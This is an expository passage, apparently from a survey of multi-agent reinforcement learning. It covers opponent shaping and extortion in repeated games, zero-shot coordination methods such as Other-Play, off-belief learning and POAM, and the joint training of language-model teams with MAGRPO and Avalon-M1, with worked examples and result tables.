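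The results were weaker when the planner had to estimate returns from samples. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then reached only 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

### Reciprocity in newer methods

Recent methods avoid LOLA's second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes one of them, Advantage Alignment, which changes only the advantage in a policy gradient method such as PPO. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agent i uses

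A*ᵢ = Aᵢ + βγ Σⱼ Cᵢ · Aⱼ, summed over all other agents j

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the advantages of the current joint action for agents i and j, β sets the strength of the shaping, and Cᵢ is the discounted sum of agent i's own past advantages. Suppose an action costs agent i 1 point of advantage and gives another agent 3, with βγ = 0.5. If things have gone well for agent i, with Cᵢ = 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and training encourages the action. If Cᵢ = −2, it is −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help others after good experiences and to withhold help after bad ones. The method works with more than two agents and with partial views, but agent i needs an estimate of what is good for the others.

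In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without any shaping formula. Their agents had recurrent networks, which can adapt within a game by remembering what the other player has done, even while their weights stay fixed. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemma games, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed random strategy whose moves depended only on the previous round. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during play.

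Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if Weis and colleagues told them at the start who the opponent was, or if they trained only with other learners. Weis and colleagues explain this with further experiments in three steps:

1. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent and find a good reply within one game.
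2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. It made cooperation the other's best reply while keeping the larger share of the payoff for itself.
3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

The third step was not fully reliable. Some pairs using a standard actor-critic method later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Pairs using Weis and colleagues' method, which plans with a learned model of the game, kept cooperating.

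Weis and colleagues consider this a scalable path to cooperation, since language models also adapt to what they read and learn from varied data. Their agents update separately and make no assumption about each other's learning rule. But a single research team gave both learners the same algorithm and the same mixture of opponents, and training with the wrong mixture led to defection. Two companies training their own agents would each have to choose a suitable mixture, and these experiments don't test what happens if only one does.

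### When shaping becomes exploitation

The techniques that lead two shapers to cooperate also let one shaper exploit an ordinary learner. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes how M-FOS commonly exploits ordinary learners when it trains against them but learns reciprocity when it trains with another M-FOS agent. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. They leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function. Dafoe and colleagues had warned more generally that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones.

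Language models can be exploited in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes. It needed no access to the learner's weights. The shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and the learner with 0.10, while two ordinary learners playing each other got 1 each. An ordinary learner given a similar summary couldn't shape its opponent, so the running count alone did not explain the result.

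Shaping helped both sides when their interests were closer. In Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 because most runs settled on hunting hares. When a shaper replaced one of them, both agents averaged 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the shaper led the ordinary learner to cooperate in every run. But when they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while the ordinary learner defected, as A's robot does in the corridor game. A summed objective can make an agent exploitable even when it is the shaper.

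A company can freeze its agent's weights before deployment so that nobody can influence later updates, but the agent can still be extorted if it adapts during play. The agent that Weis and colleagues extorted in their second step was frozen. An agent that always defects is safe from extortion, but it gives up the gains from cooperation. Du and colleagues describe the harder goal of cooperating with partners who reciprocate while resisting those who try to exploit. They think agents need to meet sufficiently varied behaviour during training to learn this.

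## What can a designer do who controls only some of the agents?

Suppose the warehouse pays companies A and B for total deliveries, so that all the robots share a goal again. Company A still can't change how company B's robots learn. It can train its own robots with a varied set of practice partners and hope that company B's robots resemble some of them. Or it can use a training method that avoids arbitrary conventions, which works best if company B uses it too.

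### Practising with teammates that don't learn

In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork, which is to build an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. A robot that joins an existing robot soccer team faces this problem. The teammates may behave oddly, but they aren't trying to make the team fail.

Methods for ad hoc teamwork usually control a single agent, whereas company A will have several robots in the building. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced N-agent ad hoc teamwork, in which the designer controls N members of a team of M. The designer looks for network weights θ that maximise

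E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ], with team ~ X(U, C(θ))

where C(θ) is the set of controlled agents, U is the set of uncontrolled ones, and the sampling procedure X picks a new team for every episode. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, X chooses N at random between 1 and M − 1, then fills the other places from U. The expectation therefore covers teams with one controlled agent as well as teams with only one stranger.

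Training one robot and copying it isn't enough, as a small game from the same paper shows. Suppose three robots reach the corridor together, and the team scores only if exactly one enters. Company B's robots each enter with probability 1/3. If company A has one robot there, which enters with probability p, the team succeeds with probability

(1 − p) · 4/9 + p · 4/9 = 4/9

because the other two robots are as likely to send exactly one into the corridor as to send none. Every p scores the same, so training could settle on any of them. If company A now puts the same policy in two robots, the team succeeds with probability (1 − p)(1/3 + p). That is 4/9 at best, and 0 if training happened to settle on p = 1. Two robots that train together can instead learn that one always enters and the other always waits. They succeed whenever company B's robot waits, which is two thirds of the time.

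Wang and colleagues' method, policy optimisation with agent modelling (POAM), trains the controlled agents together and helps them recognise their teammates:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads an agent's own history and outputs a short list of numbers e, called an embedding.
2. Two decoders use e to predict what each teammate currently observes and does. Training reduces the squared error of the predicted observations and raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the teammates' real actions.
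3. The agent's policy and critic take e as an extra input, so the agent can behave differently with different teammates.

*Shapley Machine* (2025) describes POAM as essentially independent PPO with this embedding added. The decoders need the teammates' true observations and actions, but only during training. The critic learns from every team member's experience, while the policy learns only from the experience of the controlled agents, because PPO's policy updates are sensitive to data that other policies produced.

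Wang and colleagues trained POAM alongside five fixed teams, each produced by a different standard algorithm such as QMIX or MAPPO. POAM ended with the highest returns on three of five tasks (a hunting game and two StarCraft battles). On the other two, independent PPO trained in the same mixed teams eventually matched it. This is unsurprising, since POAM's embedding contains only information already in the agent's history. Both methods did worse with teams from new random seeds, but POAM kept a significant lead on three tasks.

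### A critic that receives the strangers' histories

A critic can also use the histories of teammates whose learning the designer doesn't control, and McAlinden and colleagues showed in October 2026 when this helps. Let **h**ᶜ be the controlled agents' histories and **h**ᵘ the uncontrolled agents'. The two ways of estimating an action's advantage are

Q̂ − V(**h**ᶜ) and Q̂ − V(**h**ᶜ, **h**ᵘ)

where Q̂ estimates the action's value from recorded play. Both are unbiased for accurate critics, and with the same Q̂ in both, the second has lower variance exactly when

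ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q)

Here σ_V and σ_Q measure how much the baseline V and the action's true value Q vary with the teammates' histories, and ρ is the correlation between V and Q. So the extra input helps if teammates who are good for the team in general are also good for this action.

In McAlinden and colleagues' example, two controlled and four uncontrolled agents each output 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 if all six match. In half the episodes, each uncontrolled agent outputs 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each outputs 1 with probability 0.75. The controlled agents currently both output 0 in 80% of rounds and both output 1 in the rest, so the team's average score is 0.52 when the uncontrolled agents favour 0, 0.07 when they favour 1, and 0.30 overall.

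Suppose the controlled agents play 0 and the team scores. Without the teammates' histories, the critic compares that point with 0.30, although much of the success came from having teammates who favour 0. With their histories, it uses 0.52 instead, and the variance of the advantage estimate for playing 0 falls from 0.221 to 0.124. But if the controlled agents played 0 in only 20% of rounds, the team would generally do better with teammates who favour 1, while playing 0 would still work better with those who favour 0. The correlation would be −1, and the extra input would raise the variance to about 0.26.

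McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the extra input helps on average because it tends to help with the actions that a policy takes most often, and in their experiments it never hurt performance. They added it to a version of POAM and to a transformer method, and both learned the matching game much faster. In a cooperative hunting game, the transformer method scored higher with all four types of teammate, and the improvement was significant with three. In a StarCraft battle of 8 units against 9, the POAM version improved significantly with all five types of teammate, while the transformer method showed no significant difference.

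The teammates in these tests were new but came from the same distribution as the training teammates. Company A could arrange that only if it knew roughly how company B's robots behave.

### Training against relabelled partners

Company A may know nothing about company B's robots except that their designers face the same problem. Hu and colleagues therefore ask which learning rule separate designers should agree on. They propose Other-Play, which uses the problem's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, where two players must pull the same lever to score, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever isn't.

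Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the score with the partner from the same run. Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], averaged over all symmetries φ

The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the levers in every episode. An agent that always pulls its "lever 3" then finds its partner on each of the nine levers equally often, so the two match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Relabelling never changes the 0.9-point lever, so two agents that pull it earn 0.9. Across 30 runs, Other-Play agents learned to pull this lever and coordinated with agents from other runs.

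In Hanabi, swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, and Other-Play uses this symmetry in training. Adding it to the SAD method raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. For the SAD variant that also predicts whether cards are playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. In games with board game players, the agent trained with Other-Play outscored the self-play agent on 15 of 20 decks and tied on two, although it and its human partners still lost all their lives in 45% of games.

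Other-Play excludes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't disrupt it. Treutlein and colleagues show a similar limitation in a two-round lever game they devised, where they prove that Other-Play is suboptimal unless all its runs settle on equivalent policies.

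The designer must also know the symmetries in advance. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked the symmetries depend on the kitchen layout. "Up" and "down" may be interchangeable in one layout but not in another, so no single list covers the whole game. When they shuffled two recipe ingredients in OvercookedV2, Other-Play's cross-play scores on the six layouts ranged from −11 to 62, compared with −81 to 40 for ordinary self-play.

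Part of the problem was a symmetry they had not included. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, repeated the test on the layout Demo Cook Simple but centred each agent's view on the agent itself, and Other-Play's cross-play score rose from 47 to 117. With the original view, the agents had formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, which shuffling the ingredients could not prevent.

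### Taking past actions at face value

Off-belief learning removes private codes without a list of symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train an agent to interpret every past action as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen it, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of action a after history hᵢ is

Q(a | hᵢ) = E[ r + V₁(next situation) ]

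where the average runs over everything that could have happened if π₀ had chosen all the earlier actions, and V₁ is the return if everyone then follows π₁. The new policy chooses actions with probabilities

π₁(a | hᵢ) ∝ exp( Q(a | hᵢ) / T )

where a low temperature T makes it choose the best action almost every time.

Suppose π₀ acts at random in the Cat and Dog game, where Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. If Bob assumes that Alice switched the light at random, he learns nothing about the animal from it. A guess would average 0, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5. Using the light is then worth 0.5 to Alice, and ending the game is worth 1. If she removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and names it, which is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes it, which is the right choice with a stranger.

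Only past actions count as random. Hu and colleagues contrast this with cognitive hierarchies, an older idea in which each agent learns the best reply to a simpler one. The difference matters because if Alice expected Bob to act at random after she removed the wall, she would average about −4.8 by removing it, so she would end the game instead.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and T, only one policy π₁ satisfies these equations. Two companies that solve them exactly therefore get the same policy without communicating. At this level, they get the same policy even if they choose different π₀, as long as each π₀ ignores private information. The proofs cover games of limited length in which agents take turns.

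The resulting agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi self-play without any conventions, about 3 points less than agents that use them. Designers can recover part of this loss by repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. The resulting level 2 agent assumes its partner acts sensibly. If the partner avoids a move that looks useful, for example, the agent infers the partner probably knows of a problem. These agents scored higher in cross-play than agents trained with earlier methods, particularly at the higher levels, and cooperated better with a bot that imitates human play.

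Off-belief learning needs more from the simulator than ordinary training does, because the program has to generate a complete situation that fits an agent's history, set the simulator to it and continue from there. Companies that use several levels of off-belief learning must also agree on how many levels to use.

### A larger bonus for random choices

A simpler approach is to increase the bonus for randomness that many training methods already include. The light in Cat and Dog shows how this can prevent a code. If a and b describe how strongly Alice and Bob lean towards one code, from −1 to 1, the expected score is 10ab. A bonus with weight β on the randomness of both choices subtracts roughly β(a² + b²)/2 when the leanings are small. Alice's slope is then

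10b − βa

and Bob's is 10a − βb. Suppose both leanings are 0.1. With β = 4, each slope is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the leanings grow into a code. With β = 12, each slope is −0.2, so they fade. Options that are better for a clear reason can keep a higher probability, and after training the agent always takes its most probable action.

In Hanabi, a larger entropy bonus nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. Forkel and colleagues recommend that designers try a much wider range of weights for this bonus than usual and judge each by both its self-play and cross-play scores. But they note that in some tasks this method can't find the best policy that is free of arbitrary choices.

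Chirra and colleagues list published results for the card game Yokai, here with nine cards and perfect memory:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Independent PPO with a high bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

All three remedies help, but none comes close to the 7.5 a team can score with its own partners. Programs written by language models have since scored higher in cross-play.

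### Building a set of practice partners

Company A can also create unfamiliar partners for its agent to train with. In fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, the designer first trains several teams by self-play with different random seeds. The designer saves copies from the start, middle and end of each run, so the collection includes beginners as well as experts. The designer then keeps these partners' policies fixed and trains a new agent to maximise its average score with them. Because the partners use different conventions, the new agent can't rely on any single convention.

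The partners may still be too similar. In the task where four agents must spread out to four goals, Kang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score from 77 to only 236, while self-play scores stayed near 990.

Their own method, state blocking, creates partners that differ more systematically. It picks a situation from recorded play, such as an agent standing on a certain square, and trains partners with a penalty for coming near it:

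reward − α / (distance to the blocked situation + ε)

The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and ε keeps the fraction finite. To avoid the blocked situation, the partners have to find another way to do the task. The main agent spends about half its training with such partners and half with copies of itself, and never receives the penalty. Blocking an essential situation, such as picking up a plate, would produce useless partners, so the method compares the expected return with and without each block and gradually stops choosing blocks that reduce the return too much.

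The table shows self-play and cross-play scores over ten seeds in the spreading task and four Overcooked kitchens.

| Task | Independent PPO | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 990 / 77 | 987 / 236 | 982 / 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
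| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious co-play closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the kitchens, partly by lowering the self-play score. State blocking had the highest cross-play score everywhere. Removing the blocked partners cut its cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 38, so those partners account for most of the gain there. Forty people played short games with the agents, and state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens tested.

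Agents can observe everything in these tasks, and walking around a blocked square naturally produces different routes, though it may not produce different signals. Fictitious co-play, at least, did poorly in OvercookedV2, where agents must communicate, with cross-play scores between 1 and 46. Its self-play scores were also below 100, so the agents had not learned the task well.

### Recognising the type of partner

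Adding more partners can make training harder because a single agent has to suit them all. Ni and colleagues found that such agents tend to learn a compromise that works tolerably with every partner and stop adapting. Their method trains a specialist for each type of partner and chooses among the specialists during play.

To sort the partners into types, it compares how well pairs A and B do when mixed with how well each does on its own:

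s(A, B) = [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ] / [ J(A¹, A²) + J(B¹, B²) ]

Two Cat and Dog pairs with the same code have a similarity of 20/20 = 1, and two with opposite codes have a similarity of −20/20 = −1. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs and chooses the number of groups. The designer then trains one specialist per group, and also trains networks to predict a partner's next subgoal, such as fetching an onion. One of these networks learns from all the partners, and each of the others learns from a single group.

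When the agent meets a stranger, it starts with a random specialist. It then finds the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network and switches to that group's specialist. In six of seven Overcooked kitchens, this method matched or beat a single agent trained on the same ten partners. When Ni and colleagues limited what the agents could see, it did so in all seven. In one kitchen, they varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75, and the method's advantage grew as partners were added.

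The designer has to define the subgoals by hand. Ni and colleagues used 44, though 6 worked almost as well. The strangers in these tests were also trained with the same algorithm as the practice partners, but with differently altered rewards.

### Following the partner's attention

Avoiding arbitrary choices doesn't help when the agents have to make one. Benintendi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards, none of which stands out. Self-play agents learn to agree on a colour or position, but agents they didn't train with don't share that agreement. Other-Play prevents such agreements, so agents pick at random and match only about one time in five, even with their own training partners.

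Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, gives each agent its partner's attention map as an extra input during the game. The map shows how much weight the partner's network puts on each part of the image it receives, and it is translated into the agent's own relabelled view. An added training objective encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents have seven steps to converge on a card before they choose.

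In this game, MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. Independent PPO, Other-Play and a high randomness bonus all stayed at chance with strangers. MATE also fell to chance when Benintendi and colleagues removed the relabelling, the shared maps or the focus on objects. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play and independent PPO scored 0.23. The results were less clear in Demo Cook Simple, where the agents' fields of view overlap little. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, a high randomness bonus scored 125 and Other-Play scored 117, but the uncertainty in the high bonus's score is larger than the 7-point gap between it and MATE.

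MATE needs the same symmetries as Other-Play, a program that detects relevant objects during training, and a partner that shares its attention map. Companies A and B would therefore have to agree on a standard format for company B's robots to send their maps to company A's. People might provide a similar signal through their gaze, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners.

### What each method still assumes

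| Method | What the designer needs | What the partner should be like |
|---|---|---|
| POAM | Practice teammates, and records of what they observe and do | Similar to the practice teammates |
| Other-Play | A list of the task's symmetries | Trained with Other-Play on the same symmetries |
| Off-belief learning | A simulator that can start from imagined situations | Trained with the same starting assumption and number of levels |
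| High randomness bonus | A weight that prevents codes without preventing learning | Trained in the same way |
| Fictitious co-play | Many self-play runs | Similar to some partner in the collection |
| State blocking | Penalties that lead to useful alternative behaviour | Similar to partners that avoid certain situations |
| Partner-type inference | A collection of partners and a list of subgoals | Similar to one of the groups |
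| Joint attention (MATE) | Symmetries and an object detector | Trained with MATE and able to share its attention |

Two companies that agree on a learning rule can keep their data, networks and schedules to themselves, so they commit to much less than they would in joint training. However, most of the evidence for Other-Play, off-belief learning, the randomness bonus and MATE comes from runs of one program, which is the most favourable case. The tests with people are more informative, because nobody had trained the players to follow the method. In these tests, the results for Other-Play in Hanabi and state blocking in Overcooked are encouraging.

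Company A can build a collection of practice partners without company B's agreement, but it can't easily tell whether the collection is good enough. Chirra and colleagues point out that testing an agent with new and varied partners doesn't settle the question, because those partners may also differ from the ones it will meet in use. Records of company B's robots at work would help more than another hundred self-play runs.

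These methods also assume that the partner has stopped learning. Wang and colleagues note that uncontrolled teammates might adapt in turn, but they trained with fixed teammates, as did McAlinden and colleagues. If company B updates its robots every week, their behaviour may gradually move outside the range that company A prepared for, even if company A's practice partners were representative at the start.

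## How are teams of language models trained together?

Developers increasingly build teams of language models. One model might write code while another tests it, or a lead model might divide a research question among several workers. Most of these models have never been trained together, but a developer who owns all of them can train them as one cooperative team using methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning. Some of that field's standard tools, especially the centralised critic, require a lot of computation when used with language models.

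### Prompts, responses and one score

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP. In one of their tasks, two small models write a Python program together without seeing each other's code. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function, which should call the helper.

| Part of the Dec-POMDP | In a team of language models | In the coding task |
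|---|---|---|
| Observation | A prompt | The problem and the model's role, later also error reports |
| Action | A complete response | One function |
| Shared reward | One score for all the responses together | Points for structure, valid syntax, tests passed and use of the helper |
| State | The external programs and the user, whose state the trainer can't record | The problem and the code so far |
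| Horizon | The maximum number of turns | One turn or several |

As with robots, each model acts on its own history, which consists of its past prompts and responses. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds the models' vocabulary, maximum response length and context window to the definition. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much history the model can use.

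A designer could instead treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. There would be fewer actions to choose from but many more steps, and scoring a single token would be of little use because only the whole text works or fails. Treating the whole response as the action keeps episodes short but makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰³⁵ possible responses of 200 tokens. Liu and colleagues chose whole responses but consider the best choice an open question.

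They also assume that all the models respond at the same time. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) relaxes this by letting each agent choose a new multi-step action whenever it finishes the last one, while its teammates continue theirs.

Liu and colleagues use a small game to explain why they reward the team rather than each model. The team gets 10 if both models play A, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer splits these scores so that each model gets 5 if both play A, but if only one does, it gets 1 and the model that played B gets 6. A model whose partner plays A then does better by playing B, so the team ends up with 7, or with 6 on average if both choose at random. Splitting the 7 into 4 and 3 would avoid this, but safe splits are harder to find with more agents and longer tasks. With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always an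 equilibrium, although training can still settle on a worse one, as it did in the shelf game.

### MAGRPO, step by step

Multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), Liu and colleagues' method, extends a popular method for training single language models called GRPO. GRPO has no critic. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. MAGRPO does the same with joint responses:

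1. The training program draws a task and gives each model its own prompt.
2. Each model generates G responses. The first responses of all the models form one joint response, the second responses form another, and so on.
3. A reward model or a set of rules gives each joint response g a single score r⁽ᵍ⁾.
4. If the task has more turns, each model receives a new prompt, for example with error messages, and responds again. This creates G separate conversations.
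5. For each turn t, the program adds up the rewards from that turn to the end, which gives the return Rₜ⁽ᵍ⁾.
6. It subtracts the group's average to get the advantage, Aₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ = Rₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ − (1/G) Σ Rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, where the sum runs over all G conversations.
7. It updates every model i with the same advantages:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α · (1/G) Σ Aₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ | hᵢ,ₜ⁽ᵍ⁾), summed over all g

Suppose four pairs of functions score 4, 2, 3 and 3. The average is 3, so the advantages are +1, −1, 0 and 0. Training makes both models more likely to write their functions from the first pair and less likely to write those from the second. If the second pair scored low only because of a bug in the main function, the model that wrote the helper is penalised for a good function. COMA's baseline was designed to reduce this noise from teammates.

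The group average replaces a centralised critic's estimate V(**h**). The average is centralised because it comes from the whole team's score, but it does not require training another network. After training, each model responds to its own prompts without using the team's score or the group average.

The comparison is least noisy in the first turn, when all G conversations start from the same prompts. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that later prompts differ because the earlier exchanges differed. If one team starts its second turn with nearly finished code and another with broken code, the first will probably score higher even if both make equally good repairs. These differences again add noise but no systematic error, for the same reason as with COMA's baseline. A critic could reduce the noise by estimating each conversation's expected score before the repair.

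### Why many methods avoid a large critic

A centralised critic for a team of language models has to process everything the models have read and written, so it would probably have to be a large language model itself. Liu and colleagues argue that centralised critics and mixing networks scale poorly to language models' large sets of actions and observations. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* calls a centralised critic expensive and unstable at this scale. COMA's critic, which outputs a value for every action an agent could take, would need 10¹⁰³⁵ outputs for the 200-token responses above.

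Training without a critic also has drawbacks. *History Matters* (2026) describes centralised information as useful for handling partial views and estimating returns over long tasks. A group average requires the team to attempt every task several times. Liu and colleagues describe MAGRPO as effective on short tasks and leave open which approach is best in general.

### What MAGRPO achieved

In the coding task, Liu and colleagues compared a pair of trained 3-billion-parameter models with a single 7-billion-parameter model. They used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. Some of these are too simple to divide sensibly, so the researchers also built CoopHumanEval from problems that can be split. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

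| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, fine-tuned with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3B models working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained 3B models, the second seeing the first's code | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two 3B models trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

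Training made a large difference to the pair. On CoopHumanEval, the pair trained for one turn beat the fine-tuned single model, even though neither model in the pair saw the other's code. On HumanEval, neither the one-turn pair nor the pair trained over several turns clearly beat the single model. The pair trained over several turns received error reports between turns, which the single model didn't, so its lead doesn't come from teamwork alone.

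The trained models divided the work in several ways. Often the helper solved the core of the problem and the main function added a backup in case the helper was wrong, which is sensible because the model writing the main function can't see the helper's code. In other cases, the main function split the problem into parts and left some of them to the helper.

MAGRPO's results in writing are weaker evidence, though they look even better. Two models trained with MAGRPO to summarise Reddit posts reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a larger single model. But the reward measured the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, and none of the models used for comparison had trained on it.

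### Three ways to divide the learning

One approach is to train only the orchestrator, the model that hands out the work, and freeze the workers' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that K2.5's orchestrator can direct up to 100 workers across 1,500 coordinated steps, and that the later K2.6 can direct 300 across 4,000. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot froze the workers because of ambiguous credit assignment and instability. If a research answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the question badly or a worker may have misread a page. Freezing the workers at least keeps them from learning the wrong lesson from the orchestrator's mistakes. It also keeps the orchestrator's environment stationary, since only one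 model is learning. But the workers can't learn to check each other's work or write more useful reports.

A second approach, used by MAGRPO, trains all the agents on one shared advantage. It is simple, and Zarov and colleagues cite independent PPO's results on StarCraft as a reason to expect it to work. Its drawback is that teammates' successes and mistakes add noise to each agent's training signal.

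The third approach trains each model with a central critic, as MAPPO does with smaller networks. The critic can estimate how well each conversation will go before it ends, which matters most in long tasks. But the developer has to train and run another large model.

Some methods fall in between and estimate each agent's contribution separately, for instance by comparing the result with what the team would have achieved without that agent. According to Zarov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a team reward plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness. It is unclear how common each approach is in commercial products. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found nothing in public descriptions of them about whether the companies train their models for teamwork.

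### Training together and training alone

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to collaborate best if they train together. In their method, MAPoRL, the models first answer a question independently, then discuss their answers over several rounds. A verifier scores the answers and the discussion. All the models learn from these scores, each with its own value function, so MAPoRL has no central critic.

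An example with invented numbers shows why training one model alone might fail. Two models can each either check the other's answer or ignore it. The team is right 90% of the time if both check, 60% if neither does and 50% if only one does, because that model sometimes gives up a correct answer. If a designer trains one model with a frozen partner that never checks, checking lowers the score from 60% to 50%, so the model learns to stop. If the partner checks with probability q, checking pays when

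0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.6(1 − q)

which holds for q above 0.2. Two models that learn together and both start above that level push each other towards always checking. If both start below it, they push each other towards never checking, so joint training doesn't guarantee collaboration either.

Zarov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues as having shown that language models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately, but Park and colleagues compared joint and separate training directly only in a simplified game. Their experiments with language models compared jointly trained models with off-the-shelf models and with models fine-tuned on examples of good collaboration. These experiments support training for collaboration, but they don't isolate the benefit of training the models at the same time.

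### An organisation that shares one set of weights

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning published the most detailed study of the second approach in November 2026. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. One copy acts as chief executive (CEO). It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a reviewer. The agents share files, a message board and an archive, and can read each other's full records.

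This is parameter sharing on a very large scale, with prompts instead of identification numbers. A specialist differs from the CEO only in its prompt and the text it has processed since.

Zarov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, then trained it for 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments. These included software projects, trading simulations, games and scientific research. In most environments, training worked as follows:

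1. The program draws a task and sets the maximum number of specialists, from zero to eight. About 80% of attempts allow a team, and the rest use a single agent.
2. Sixteen separate organisations attempt the task. Each works until it finishes or reaches a deadline, which rises from two hours to just over five during training.
3. The program adds up everything an organisation has earned and compares the total with those of the other organisations in the group.
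4. The resulting advantage applies to every token that any member of the organisation wrote. Messages from teammates count only for the agent that wrote them.

The deadline makes teamwork worthwhile, because a shared reward alone does not favour fast parallel work over slow work by one agent. Zarov and colleagues also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than allowed, so the amount of hiring is partly a result of that penalty.

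During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Organisations with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. To find out how much of this advantage came from teamwork, Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked without contact, and another copy of the model picked the best answer. The table shows scores in percent on six of the benchmarks.

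| Benchmark | One agent | Eight-hire team | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
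| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

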